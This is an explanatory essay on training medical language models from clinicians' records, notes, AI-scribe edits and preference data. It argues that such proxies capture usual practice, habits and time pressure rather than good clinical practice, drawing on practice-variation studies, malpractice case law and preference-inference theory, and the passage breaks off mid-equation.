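# Aligning medical language models to clinician values: what counts as a valid proxy for good clinical practice

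## How language models learn from clinicians' records

A medical language model writes text for use in health care, such as a draft visit note, a reply to a patient's question or a suggested prescription. Aligning such a model to clinician values means training it to write what a good clinician would write and would still endorse after time to reflect. Developers train on the material clinicians produce as they work, such as notes, prescriptions and corrections to AI drafts, or they pay physicians to compare and score a model's answers. They use these sources as proxies because no dataset contains good clinical practice itself.

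All of these are proxies. A proxy is something measurable that people use in place of the thing they care about, called the target. For example, a teacher who wants to know whether a pupil understands fractions (the target) cannot observe that understanding directly, so she counts correct answers on a worksheet (the proxy). The count works well enough until the pupils memorise the worksheet. In medicine, the target is good practice, meaning care that is justified for the particular patient, given what the clinician could know at the time and what the patient wants. Measurement researchers use the term "construct validity" for how well a measure captures the concept behind it.

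### Training methods in outline

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next fragment (a word or part of one), picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts. The first round of training uses enormous quantities of general text. It makes the model fluent and teaches it a good deal of medicine, but does not specifically train it to answer as a careful physician would, so developers add further training for that purpose.

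Supervised fine-tuning is imitation. The developer collects examples, each with an input $x$ (say, the transcript of a visit) and an output $y$ (the note that the physician signed). Training then raises the probability of $y$ given $x$, fragment by fragment, by making this sum as small as possible:

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $y_t$ for the fragment at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for everything before it. The formula treats all of $y$ as correct, so if the physician signed a note with a mistake in it, the model learns to produce the mistake too.

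Preference training starts from pairs of answers to the same input, with one answer marked as better. A physician may have compared them on request, or the developer may infer the preference from clinical records. If a clinician rewrote a draft before signing it, the rewritten version is presumably better. One way to use these pairs is to fit a second model, called the reward model, that gives each answer a score $r$. Developers fit it so that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B equals $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. If the scores are equal, this probability is 50%, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 88%. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the language model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that score well.

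Direct preference optimization does without the reward model. It changes the language model itself so that the better answer $a$ gains probability relative to the worse answer $b$, and it measures both gains against $p_0$, a frozen copy of the model from before this training:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(a \mid x)}{p_0(a \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(b \mid x)}{p_0(b \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

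The function $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve as in the reward model, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to the frozen copy. With either method, the training signal includes which of two answers was preferred but not the reason for the preference.

Scoring by rubric captures some of the reasons behind a clinician's judgment. A rubric is a list of checkable criteria, usually with points attached. For a message about sinus pain, a physician might award three points if the answer asks how long the pain has lasted, award five if it names the warning signs that call for urgent care, and deduct four if it promises that an antibiotic will help. A grader, often another language model, decides which criteria the answer meets and adds up the points. Developers use the total to test a finished model or as the reward in further training, but it covers only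 the criteria that someone thought to write down.

Corrections by clinicians fit both imitation and preference training, which is much of their appeal. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, note that earlier researchers have fine-tuned models on the text after editing, and have also used the versions before and after the edit as a preference pair. Clinicians make these edits anyway, at no extra cost to the developer, and the edits mark the gap between what a model wrote and what an expert would accept. In theory, as the same paper puts it, that is "ideal supervision". Its own experiments give reasons for doubt. (All of its authors have worked at Abridge, a company that sells AI documentation software, so they know the data well and also have a stake in its usefulness.)

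### What an electronic record contains

The electronic health record is the software in which clinics and hospitals keep patients' files and clinicians do much of their work. It is nearly universal in the United States. *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (Patel, Richwine and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99% of hospitals had a government-certified system in 2024. That year, 95% of office-based physicians used some kind of electronic record, up from 42% in 2008, according to a June 2026 brief from ONC, the federal office for health information technology.

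The best-known item in the record is the clinical note, a clinician's signed account of an encounter. It usually gives what the patient reported, then what the clinician found on examination, then an assessment and a plan. Many clinicians start from a template already filled in with standard findings and change what does not fit. Ursin and Salloch (2026), in *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*, point out that insurers, managers and sometimes patients read notes, as well as other clinicians. A sentence in a note may have been written for any of these readers.

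Besides notes, clinicians' records include the messages that patients and clinicians exchange through an online portal, and orders, which are instructions for drugs, tests and referrals. They also include overrides, which are clinicians' decisions to reject or depart from a software recommendation, for instance by dismissing a warning that two drugs interact. An audit log records who did what and when, such as opening a chart or signing an entry. A developer could treat orders as outputs to imitate, overrides as evidence that the software was wrong, and the log as a measure of how much care went into a decision. Each of these uses is an interpretation of the data. Clinicians write notes and orders to look after patients, get paid and protect themselves in court, and rarely to teach a model.

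### Ambient scribes

Since about 2023, ambient scribes have drafted some of the notes in patients' records. An ambient scribe records the conversation between patient and clinician, with consent, and uses a language model to turn the recording into a draft note, which the clinician reviews, edits and signs. This is roughly the definition in *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the Cleveland Clinic's rollout. KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist* describes a checkup in Pennsylvania at which the doctor talked for half an hour instead of typing, then showed her patient a finished summary, sorted into history, examination findings and a plan for the patient's arthritis and hot flashes.

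An AI scribe selects and rearranges what it transcribes, and it leaves out small talk by design. Ursin and Salloch worry that physicians will edit the record instead of writing it. They also acknowledge that typing is not reasoning, and that a physician who types less may think and listen better.

Adoption of ambient scribes has been fast, though the figures depend heavily on what is counted. The best hospital count comes from *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), which uses data from June 2025. Of the 2,784 US hospitals that used inpatient record software from Epic, the country's largest vendor, 62.6% belonged to a health system that had installed an ambient scribe or was installing one. The share of clinicians who use a scribe is surely lower, because all of a health system's hospitals are counted even if only a dozen of its doctors are trying the tool.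 HealthDay's *AI Scribe Use Modestly Reduces Clinical Documentation Time* (2026) reports on a study of 8,581 outpatient clinicians at five US academic institutions, 21% of whom had adopted one.

Survey estimates of how many British general practitioners (GPs) use AI scribes differ widely. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, found that 40% of 598 GPs used a scribe, on average in 60% of their consultations. *Ambient AI in primary care* reported use by 14% of 1,003 GPs in August 2025. The first sample was younger than the British GP workforce, but age probably does not explain the gap, since that survey's weighted estimate was 43%.

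Physicians are also increasingly using AI to draft messages. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 19% of 1,342 physicians used AI to draft replies to patients' portal messages, and 28% used it for billing codes, charts or visit notes.

These tools matter for training because the software can keep both versions each time a clinician changes a draft. *Beyond human ears* cites one health system where more than 7,000 physicians used scribes in over 2.5 million encounters within 14 months, a scale at which nobody could commission expert feedback.

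### A prescription on a Friday evening

Suppose that late on a Friday a physician sees a man who has had sinus pain for four days. She prescribes an antibiotic and signs a templated note that lists a full examination of the ears, throat, sinuses and chest, although she only pressed on his cheeks and looked at his throat. Then she opens a follow-up message that an AI tool has drafted for him. She deletes a sentence saying that most sinus infections clear up without antibiotics, then sends the rest unchanged.

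The clinician may have prescribed the drug because she thought it was right for this patient. In that case, she considered how ill he was, weighed the likely benefit against the side effects, and would defend the decision to a colleague, though she might still be mistaken. Or she may have prescribed it out of habit. She gives this drug to everyone who comes to her with sinus pain, however busy she is, and stopped asking herself why years ago. She may also have been short of time. With twenty more minutes, she would have explained why waiting a few days was the better plan, and he would have gone home without a prescription.

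Or she may have known something that nobody wrote down. Perhaps the man mentioned on his way out that an infection like this one spread to his eye socket last winter, while he was living abroad, and put him in hospital. That episode is not in any chart she can open, and she did not add it to the note.

Any of the four explanations could account for the deleted sentence. She may have judged it wrong for this patient, or she may always delete it. Deleting it may have been the quickest way to avoid a reply asking why he was taking the drug at all. Or the sentence may have been bad advice for a man with his history.

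The developer has a record containing a complaint (sinus pain for four days), a normal-looking examination, an antibiotic order, and two versions of a message. In supervised fine-tuning, the complaint and examination are $x$ and the order is $y$. Both are the same for all four physicians, so the sum that training minimizes and the adjustment to every parameter are also the same. Preference training doesn't distinguish the physicians either. It treats the message without the sentence as the better answer and the draft as the worse one, which moves the model slightly towards leaving such sentences out, whichever physician made the edit.

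More data would not separate considered judgement from the other reasons clinicians prescribe. Imagine 100 visits with matching records, 60 of which end in an antibiotic: 20 from considered judgement, 15 from habit, 15 from haste and 10 because of something unrecorded. A model that fits these data well gives the antibiotic a probability of 60%. With 100,000 such visits, the estimate becomes more precise but stays at 60%, with the same mix of reasons behind it. If the time of the visit were added to the input, the model would learn to prescribe more often on Friday evenings, when visits are more rushed. A researcher could use the time to compare rushed visits with unrushed ones, but ordinary training makes no such comparison and simply reproduces the patterns in the data.

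Edits made for an unrecorded reason are common in real data, though that reason may seem the most far-fetched of the four. Jeong and colleagues examined 30,000 de-identified encounters from a deployed scribe and estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change unsupported by the information the model had been given. Some of those changes may well have been right, as the antibiotic would be for the man with the history of eye infection. A model that imitates them learns to reach the conclusion without the fact that justified it.

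Activity data have the same problem. In *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated*, Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians at a Swedish health-care provider spent a median of 93 seconds editing a scribe draft. The researchers, some of whom work for the scribe's vendor, excluded 138,196 notes from the main analysis because the software had logged no editing time for them. Clinicians might have used those drafts unchanged, corrected them later in the record system, or discarded them. A developer who treated "no edits" as approval would count any discarded drafts as good ones.

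Anyone who wants to train a model on such material therefore has three questions to answer. Do the records reflect what physicians value, or only what they did? How can one separate judgement from habit and from shortcuts taken under pressure, when all three leave the same order in the chart? And who should validate the proxy as good enough for training or judging a model: the company that sells the model, the clinicians whose work was used, a professional body, or the patients who will receive the prescriptions?

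## Good practice and usual practice

Usual practice is what clinicians commonly do, whether or not it is justified for the patient. Much of it is also good practice, which is the target of alignment. For example, nearly all clinicians ask about allergies before prescribing penicillin, as they should. But an operation can stay popular long after trials have shown it does no good, and a better treatment can take years to catch on.

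A model trained on clinical records learns usual practice. Its developer assumes, not unreasonably, that this is close enough to good practice.

### The argument for imitation

The case for copying physicians has three steps:

1. Medical schools select physicians carefully and train them for years, and licensing boards, employers and courts then hold them to account.
2. So what physicians regularly do is mostly sound.
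3. So a model that reproduces what they regularly do will mostly act well.

Physicians' selection and training are hard to dispute as evidence of what they can do, but their accountability is weaker than it looks. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) reviews research on American malpractice trials and reports that doctors win half of the jury trials that independent medical experts think the patient should have won.

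Through most of the twentieth century, American courts officially judged a physician by the customary practice of other physicians. Under that rule, courts could fault a doctor for falling below the custom but could not fault the custom itself, so it is circular to treat a physician's clean record in court as evidence that the custom is sound. University physicians often complained to Peters that it was safer to use discredited methods along with everyone else than to depart from them.

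### Practice variation

If physicians' usual practice is mostly sound, similar groups of patients should get similar care, but often they don't. In the 1930s J. Alison Glover noticed that rates of tonsil removal differed widely between school districts in England and Wales, for no reason he could find. The physician John Wennberg made the subject famous with a study of Vermont, a small and fairly uniform state. *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care*, an account of the project that grew out of his work, says the researchers expected to find that many areas were underserved, but found large differences between areas in surgery, hospital admissions and spending, which patients' needs did not appear to explain. The account attributes these differences to a lack of clinical trials, which left physicians uncertain about when to use a service. Wennberg called variation "unwarranted" if neither illness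 nor patients' preferences could explain it.

*Sociodemographic associations of geographic variation in paediatric tonsillectomy and adenoidectomy* cites a 2015 government report which found that the rate of tonsil removal in children varied 6.5-fold across areas of Australia. Suppose that children need the operation about equally often everywhere. If the lowest rate is right, about 85% of the operations in the highest-rate area are unnecessary (5.5 out of every 6.5). If the highest rate is right, about 85% of the children who need the operation in the lowest-rate area do not get it. As the paper acknowledges, the comparison cannot establish which rate is correct, but on this assumption at least one of them must be wrong. A model trained on all the records together would learn something like the national average, which nobody chose and which is no better supported than the local rates. If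 the input included the patient's postcode, the model would learn the local rate instead.

The amount of unwarranted variation is debatable. Wennberg's method treats variation as unwarranted if it remains after researchers subtract the effects of illness and preference. *Understanding regional variation in euthanasia using geomedical frameworks* points out a weakness in this method, which is that it counts variation caused by unmeasured need as unwarranted. Still, unmeasured illness would have to differ enormously between Australian districts to explain a 6.5-fold gap.

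Agreement among physicians doesn't guarantee good practice either. Peters recalls the radical mastectomy, which removed the breast and the chest muscles beneath it. Cancer specialists were so sure of its benefits that they delayed clinical trials for decades, and the operation turned out to be no better than less disfiguring surgery. Money also influences usual practice. Peters cites findings that physicians who own a laboratory or an X-ray facility order its services far more often than physicians who don't. He advised the drafters of new malpractice rules that give custom less weight, so he has picked his examples to make a case, but the examples are real. He also quotes the physician David Eddy, who warned that anyone who measured what practitioners do and made that the standard of care would run a high risk of installing an inappropriate practice. Eddy was writing about courts in 2001,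 but the procedure he warned against is very close to supervised fine-tuning on physicians' orders.

### Mindlines

Defenders of custom can reply that much medical knowledge has never appeared in a trial or a guideline. John Gabbay and Andrée le May observed general practitioners at work and found that the GPs rarely used guidelines directly. They relied on "mindlines", which *How Knowledge Is Constructed and Exchanged in Virtual Communities of Physicians* describes as socially shared, mostly tacit knowledge and ingrained patterns of behaviour. Clinicians build mindlines from reading, experience and conversations with colleagues. For example, a GP may know that when a certain kind of parent says a child is "not herself", the child needs a visit today, without being able to explain how they know.

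If mindlines are mostly right, imitating clinicians has an advantage over writing rules, because a model trained on thousands of their decisions could pick up patterns that no committee could put into words.

The research shows that clinicians work this way, but not that the knowledge they use is correct. One longer-term aim of *Knowledge mobilisation*, a study of how staff in one English practice think about eczema, was "erasing outdated or inaccurate information" from their mindlines. Mindlines are hard to check from outside. In *Applying evidence-based medicine in general practice*, researchers interviewed GPs with the help of video recordings, and many of the GPs had trouble recalling the considerations behind their decisions. Observers often misread or missed the reasoning of those who relied most on mindlines. An experienced doctor's tacit insight may therefore look much the same as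 an unexamined habit, both to a colleague in the room and in the data. The tonsil figures also count against the more hopeful view that mindlines are well-tested shared knowledge, because such knowledge should have brought the figures for neighbouring areas closer together by now.

### Copying mostly sound conduct

Even if physicians' conduct is mostly sound, a model that copies it may not be, depending on what kinds of mistakes physicians make and what the record contains.

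A model can do better than the average physician it learned from if the record holds everything that matters and physicians make their mistakes independently. Suppose 90 out of 100 physicians choose the right dose for a child's weight, and the other ten each make a different mistake. The right dose is then by far the most likely output, so a model that always produces the most likely output gets the dose right every time.

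The 100 matching visits for sinus pain, 60 of which ended in an antibiotic, are an unfavourable case. If the 20 prescriptions from considered judgement and the 10 based on an unrecorded fact were right, the 30 from habit or haste were wrong, and the other 40 patients needed no antibiotic, then the physicians made 30 mistakes. A model that prescribes 60% of the time cannot tell these patients apart, so on average it misses 12 of the 30 who need the drug and gives it to 42 of the 70 who don't, for a total of 54 mistakes. A model that always takes the most likely action prescribes to everyone and makes 70 mistakes.

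So the physicians were right in 70% of visits, and a model that copies them faithfully is right in 46% or 30%. Imitation removes physicians' individual mistakes but preserves the ones they share, and it can add new ones when the record omits the reason for a decision. The inference from "mostly sound" practice to a model that "will mostly act well" holds for a children's dosing table but fails for sinus pain, and a developer cannot tell from the frequencies alone which situation she is in.

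### Custom in the courts

Judges have had to decide for more than a century whether someone who did the usual thing can still be negligent. They are deciding who should pay damages, so they set a minimum standard, and good practice requires more. But in both cases the question is whether following custom is enough to meet the standard.

The English case of *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957) gave professional opinion nearly complete authority. John Bolam suffered hip fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctors gave without a muscle relaxant. Psychiatrists at the time disagreed about whether to use one. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts his practice as proper, even if another body disagrees, and the jury found for the hospital. Even this rule depends on whether doctors accept a practice,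 not on how often they use it, so it protects doctors who follow a respectable minority practice. A model that always produces the most common response would omit that practice.

The House of Lords added a condition in *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy in hospital suffered respiratory failure, then a cardiac arrest that left him with catastrophic brain damage. No doctor had come to see him, and expert witnesses disagreed about whether a competent doctor who came would have put a tube into his windpipe. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a judge may reject even a sincere body of expert opinion if it has no logical basis. The experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a conclusion they can defend. He thought judges would very seldom have grounds to overrule them, and the family lost. Still, since *Bolitho* a custom protects an English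 doctor only if someone can give reasons for it, which the GPs in the video study found difficult to do.

Barbara Helling, the plaintiff in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), had been seeing the same ophthalmologists since 1959, mostly about her contact lenses. When one of them first measured her eye pressure, in 1968, she was 32 and glaucoma had already destroyed most of her field of vision. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40, because only about one person in 25,000 in that age group has the disease. The Supreme Court of Washington still found the doctors negligent as a matter of law, because the test was cheap and harmless and could have saved her sight. It quoted Justice Holmes: "What usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done". Holmes held that the standard itself is reasonable prudence, whether or not people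 usually comply with it.

The principle is sound, but its application here is doubtful. The judges considered the patient in front of them and said little about the other 24,999 people. If the pressure test wrongly flagged just 2% of healthy eyes, doctors would send about 500 people for further tests to find each true case. Three of the judges, in a separate opinion by Justice Utter, thought it illogical for a court without medical training to call the doctors unreasonable, and would have held them liable without finding fault. The legislature later passed a new statute on the standard of care, but the court confirmed in *Gates v. Jensen* that the rule still applied in Washington. Lawyers elsewhere have treated *Helling* as an oddity. A judge or developer who overrules custom needs a better source of judgement to replace it.

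In 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers whose summaries of the law influence courts, approved its first restatement of malpractice law. *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability* (Healthcare Perspectives Blog, 2025) quotes section 5, under which care is reasonable if a physician's peers would regard it as competent for a comparable provider in a comparable situation. The circumstances include the patient's condition and personal characteristics, the state of medical knowledge at the time and the resources available. An accompanying comment, which Peters quotes, adds that prevailing practice may fall short of what professionals themselves regard as competent, and following it is then no defence.

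The restatement is a compromise. Custom remains evidence, and the comments describe prevailing practice as usually competent, but custom is no longer conclusive. Jurors may not apply their own idea of good medicine either. Hall (2026), one of the restatement's three drafters, insists on this in *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively*, holding that physicians' view of competence governs. A doctor can also point to an authoritative guideline as evidence that she met the standard. Stewart and Peck (2025), in *A Bridge Too Far*, object that this lets the profession write its own standard, through guidelines that often conflict and sometimes serve their writers' interests. Hall answers that patients can still call experts to challenge a guideline. Aaron, Robertson and King (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, expect many courts to keep relying heavily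 on prevailing practice for now.

The restatement's distinction between what physicians do and what they regard as competent also applies to training data. Orders and notes record what physicians do, so a developer has to ask physicians what they regard as competent. Stewart and Peck's worry about a profession judging its own work would still apply.

### Three accounts of good care

The courts were deciding whose view of good care counts, so they did not have to settle what makes care good. Two cases help compare the answers physicians and philosophers have given to that question.

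Hall describes a sound decision that ended badly. A physician discusses the pros and cons of breast screening with a woman at low risk and advises her that she does not need a mammogram every year, in line with the recommendation of a national expert panel. Twenty months after her last scan, she learns that she has stage 3 breast cancer. A careless decision can also end well. A physician might click on the wrong name and order a mammogram for a patient with whom he has never discussed it. She assumes that he had a reason and goes. The scan finds a small tumour, and surgeons cure her.

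In 1966, the physician Avedis Donabedian proposed assessing the quality of health care by structure, process and outcome. Structure is the setting, such as staff, equipment and organisation. Process is what clinicians do for the patient, and outcome is what happens to the patient's health. He offered these as causally linked sources of evidence about quality, since a good setting makes good care more likely and good care makes a good outcome more likely. Structure does not help distinguish the two mammogram cases, because both could have happened in the same clinic. Judging them by outcome ranks them in the wrong order, while judging them by process ranks them correctly, provided that someone already knows which processes are good.

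Outcomes are more useful for judging practice when they are compared across many patients. One woman's cancer is almost no evidence about whether a two-year screening interval is wise, but a comparison of 10,000 women screened every two years with 10,000 similar women screened every year would be strong evidence. A developer who rewarded a model for the result of each case would be training it partly on luck. Luck averages out over many cases, but differences between patients may not, because sicker people tend to get more treatment and also to do worse.

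A different account starts from what medicine is for. In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre distinguished goods internal to a practice from external ones such as money and status. His example is a child who plays chess for sweets. If she wants only the sweets, she has every reason to cheat, but once she values the skill and imagination that chess requires, cheating can't get her what she wants. Similarly, a clinic can raise its income and see more patients per hour while its doctors get worse at medicine. The physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino held that the purpose of medicine is healing, by which he meant a right and good action for a particular sick person who has come for help.

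On this account, the physician who advised against yearly scans did her job well, and her patient's cancer was a misfortune, not a failure of care. The physician who clicked on the wrong name achieved nothing as a doctor, whatever the scan found. Those verdicts seem intuitively right, but the account gives a developer little to measure and leaves open who decides what counts as practising medicine well. MacIntyre held that people learn to recognise a practice's goods by taking part in it, which gives experienced practitioners great authority and could make custom the standard again. Pellegrino derived the goods of medicine from the needs of the sick, so he could allow that an entire profession might be wrong, as it was about the radical mastectomy. The ethicist Robert Veatch doubted that medicine could supply its own ends. He thought that how much pain or lost independence a longer life is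 worth is not a medical question, and that physicians have no special skill in answering it.

His objection leads to the third account, on which care is good if it fits the patient's own aims. This account explains better than the others how two patients with the same disease can both get excellent care but entirely different treatment. It also bears on Wennberg's findings. According to *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care*, where no treatment is clearly superior, variation often reflects physicians' preferences without accounting for those of informed patients.

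This account also fails on the mammograms if we judge the decisions by how things turned out, because the woman with advanced cancer surely wishes she had had the earlier scan, and the woman with the lucky scan is delighted. To get the cases right, we have to ask whether each decision suited what the woman wanted, given the information available at the time. The first physician found that out by talking to her patient, but the second never asked. Fit with the patient's aims is still not enough. A physician can understand that a man wants to be rid of his sinus pain without side effects and still pick the wrong drug. If the man asks for an antibiotic that is unlikely to help, the physician serves his aim better by explaining why than by prescribing it.

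## What it means for a physician to value something

"Clinician values" can mean three things. A physician's revealed values are the priorities that best explain her conduct. Her stated values are the ones she gives when asked. Her endorsed values are the ones she would stand by after reflecting with adequate time and information.

All three can differ in one person. Suppose the physician who prescribed an antibiotic on Friday evening has a year of orders suggesting she cares most about quick relief and short visits, but says in a survey that she tries hard to avoid unnecessary antibiotics. Then a colleague shows her the figures on her prescribing, including the side effects her patients reported, and she spends an afternoon thinking them over. She might resolve to prescribe far less, or she might decide that relief matters more to her patients than she had been willing to admit and stand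 by most of the prescriptions.

The values physicians endorse on reflection are the most sensible ones to aim for, because reflection corrects some of the haste in how they act and some of the flattery in how they describe themselves. But nobody can observe these values directly, as they can actions and statements, and the values can still fall short of good practice. Most surgeons who performed radical mastectomies would have endorsed the operation however long they reflected, because they were wrong about what it achieved.

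### Values, beliefs, skill and constraints

A physician's values are the weights she gives to the things at stake in a decision. When she treats a man with sinus pain, the things at stake include his comfort, the drug's side effects, his wishes and the harm that antibiotic resistance does to other people. Her decision also depends on her beliefs, her abilities and her circumstances.

Suppose a physician considers a faster recovery exactly as important as avoiding a bout of side effects. If she believes that an antibiotic speeds recovery in 20% of patients like hers and causes side effects in 10%, she should prescribe it. If she believes that it speeds recovery in only 5%, she should wait, even though her values are the same.

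A guideline can change a physician's beliefs without changing what she values. HealthDay's *Clinical guideline updated for management of adult rhinosinusitis* reports that an updated American guideline includes watchful waiting as an initial strategy for all patients with uncomplicated bacterial sinusitis, however severe. A physician who reads it and no longer prescribes antibiotics right away for severe cases may have changed her mind about the evidence while caring just as much about her patients' pain.

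Skill also affects what a physician prescribes. Viruses cause most acute sinus infections, and even bacterial ones can clear up untreated, as Guideline Central (2025) notes. A physician who is bad at telling the two apart may prescribe an antibiotic to be safe. Another may know that an antibiotic is unlikely to help but be unable to say so without sounding dismissive.

Constraints can also lead a physician to act against her own preference. An article in ENTtoday suggests asking patients to send an update through the clinic's messaging system after a few days of waiting, so that the physician can prescribe later if necessary. If a physician's clinic has no such system and her patient cannot return until the following Thursday, she may prescribe on Friday although she would rather wait.

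A model that copies a physician's order copies the effects of her beliefs, skill and constraints along with those of her values. Some of those constraints would not apply to the model. For example, software can check on a patient on Sunday morning.

### Why conduct fits many sets of values

*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) distinguishes forward models, which predict people's behaviour from their preferences, from inverse models, which infer their needs and desires from their behaviour. Imitation training produces predictions of behaviour without this inference. In *The inversion problem: Why algorithms should infer mental state and not just predict behavior* (2024), cited in *Behavior Latticing* (2026), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan argue that algorithms should make the inference.

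Working backwards is hard even with only two possible actions. Let $v$ be how much better a physician thinks prescribing is than waiting, with a negative number if she thinks it is worse. Let $t$ be the extra pull towards prescribing that comes from being short of time. Suppose that her chance of prescribing follows the same S-shaped curve as in preference training:

$$P(\text{prescribe}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v+t)}}$$

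Dr Shah values antibiotics for sinus pain and decides well. Dr Lund values restraint but decides under pressure.

| | Value of prescribing, $v$ | Pull of time pressure, $t$ | Sum | Chance of prescribing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Shah | +0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | 60% |
| Dr Lund | −0.8 | +1.2 | +0.4 | 60% |

Their orders will look alike however many visits a developer collects, because the data determine only the sum $v + t = 0.4$, not the value of either term. If the developer assumes that physicians decide well, he will conclude that both doctors favour antibiotics. He might then build a model that always prescribes them even though it is under no time pressure, which is the opposite of what Dr Lund would want.

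Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general version of this result. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns those scores into behavior $\pi$ and includes the person's biases, so that $p(R) = \pi$. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function, because a planner can produce $\pi$ regardless of the reward. A doctor who prescribes to everyone might therefore value restraint above all else and have a planner that always prescribes.

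Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out that silly one. A physician who values antibiotics and picks the option she considers best behaves exactly like one who values restraint and picks the option she considers worst. Reversing the signs of the reward and the planner turns one description into the other and adds almost nothing to its length. Some of the simplest descriptions are even worse, such as one in which the physician has no preferences and just does what she does. A realistic account that included her fatigue, her fear of complaints and her patchy knowledge of the evidence would be longer than any of these.

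The paper conjectures that realistic accounts are always longer and supports this with informal arguments. Its formal results also assume a "reasonable" programming language for measuring simplicity. But the basic ambiguity exists without either assumption, as the two doctors illustrate.

People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and the mistakes those others tend to make. They hold that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions.

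### What would break the tie

Economists face a similar problem when people save too little for retirement. *How are preferences revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences, which make sense of a person's actions, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. It lists five conditions that make the two more likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and choices whose effects are spread over time.

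Their evidence comes from savings and investment, where people choose for themselves, while a physician chooses for someone else. But all five conditions are easy to find in a clinic. For instance, the software may have preselected the antibiotic, and a sales representative may have praised it over lunch. A shorter visit is an immediate benefit, while antibiotic resistance comes years later.

The same paper discusses six approaches to identifying normative preferences. Researchers can model the bias explicitly, as the example does with $t$. They can look at choices people make actively instead of by default, choices people make after long experience, or the combined choices of many people. They can also ask people what they prefer, or study the preferences of well-informed people.

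Relying on experienced physicians and combining many physicians' choices are both riskier in medicine than they sound. Long experience can improve a physician's judgement, but it can also turn an old mistake into a habit. Combining choices works when similar people make noisy errors, according to a passage quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Revealed preferences* (2008). But like imitation, combining choices preserves shared errors, such as those of a clinic where everyone is rushed on Friday evening.

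A researcher could compare Dr Shah and Dr Lund on a quiet Tuesday. With no pressure ($t = 0$), Dr Shah still prescribes 60% of the time, while Dr Lund's rate drops to 31%. To draw a conclusion from this, the researcher has to assume that Tuesday's patients are about as ill as Friday's and that a quiet clinic removes the pressure.

She also has to assume that time pressure distorts Dr Lund's values instead of expressing them, which no schedule can confirm. Perhaps Dr Lund prescribes quickly on Fridays because eight other people are waiting, one with chest pain, and she thinks they deserve her time more than a man with a sore face does. In that case, the faster prescription reflects a value she might endorse. Asking her would be informative but not conclusive. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

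### An audit of physicians and models

If physicians' values differ, a developer has to decide whose values to look for, as well as how to find them. Jeong and colleagues address a mild form of this problem by separating "global" edits to AI-written notes from "personal" ones, which reflect preferences such as using bullet points. Disagreements are more serious when physicians have to choose between a patient's wishes and her safety.

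*What Does the AI Doctor Value?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, May 2026) compared physicians with language models on 50 such dilemmas. One concerns a girl born at 25 weeks who is on a ventilator with severe bleeding on both sides of her brain. She could survive, possibly with severe disability. Her parents want all life-sustaining treatment, while several clinicians worry that it is disproportionate. The choice is between continuing intensive care and removing the breathing tube to provide comfort care.

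GPT-5.2 drafted the dilemmas from cases in the medical ethics literature, then revised them for clinical plausibility, ethical tension, neutral style and balance between the options. It also labelled each option as promoting, violating or being neutral towards each of four principles: autonomy (the patient's wishes), beneficence (the patient's interests), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (fairness to everyone). An automatic check rejected cases in which one option was better in every respect.

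Of the 287 cases that passed this process, physicians reviewed 110 and rejected 60, often because the answer depended mainly on clinical evidence or because the dilemma was contrived. They edited 24 of the remaining 50, typically changing 42% of the words. A second physician, who could not see the first reviewer's decisions, had to approve each case. This checking is thorough, but it also selects for disagreement, so the results can't be used to estimate how often physicians differ in ordinary clinics.

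Twenty physicians each chose an option in all 50 dilemmas without seeing the ethical labels. In 21 dilemmas, neither option received more than 70% of the votes. The appendices report five more physicians, bringing the panel to 25. All practised in the United States, and most were recruited through academic medical centres. They had no time limit, so their answers are probably closer to the values they endorse than orders written in a rush would be.

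To recover priorities from these choices, the researchers gave each option +1 for promoting a principle, −1 for violating it and 0 for neutrality. Then they subtracted the scores of option 2 from those of option 1. If $\Delta_{i,A}$ is the difference on autonomy in case $i$, and so on for the other principles, the probability $p_i$ of choosing option 1 follows from four weights:

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = w_A\Delta_{i,A} + w_B\Delta_{i,B} + w_N\Delta_{i,N} + w_J\Delta_{i,J}$$

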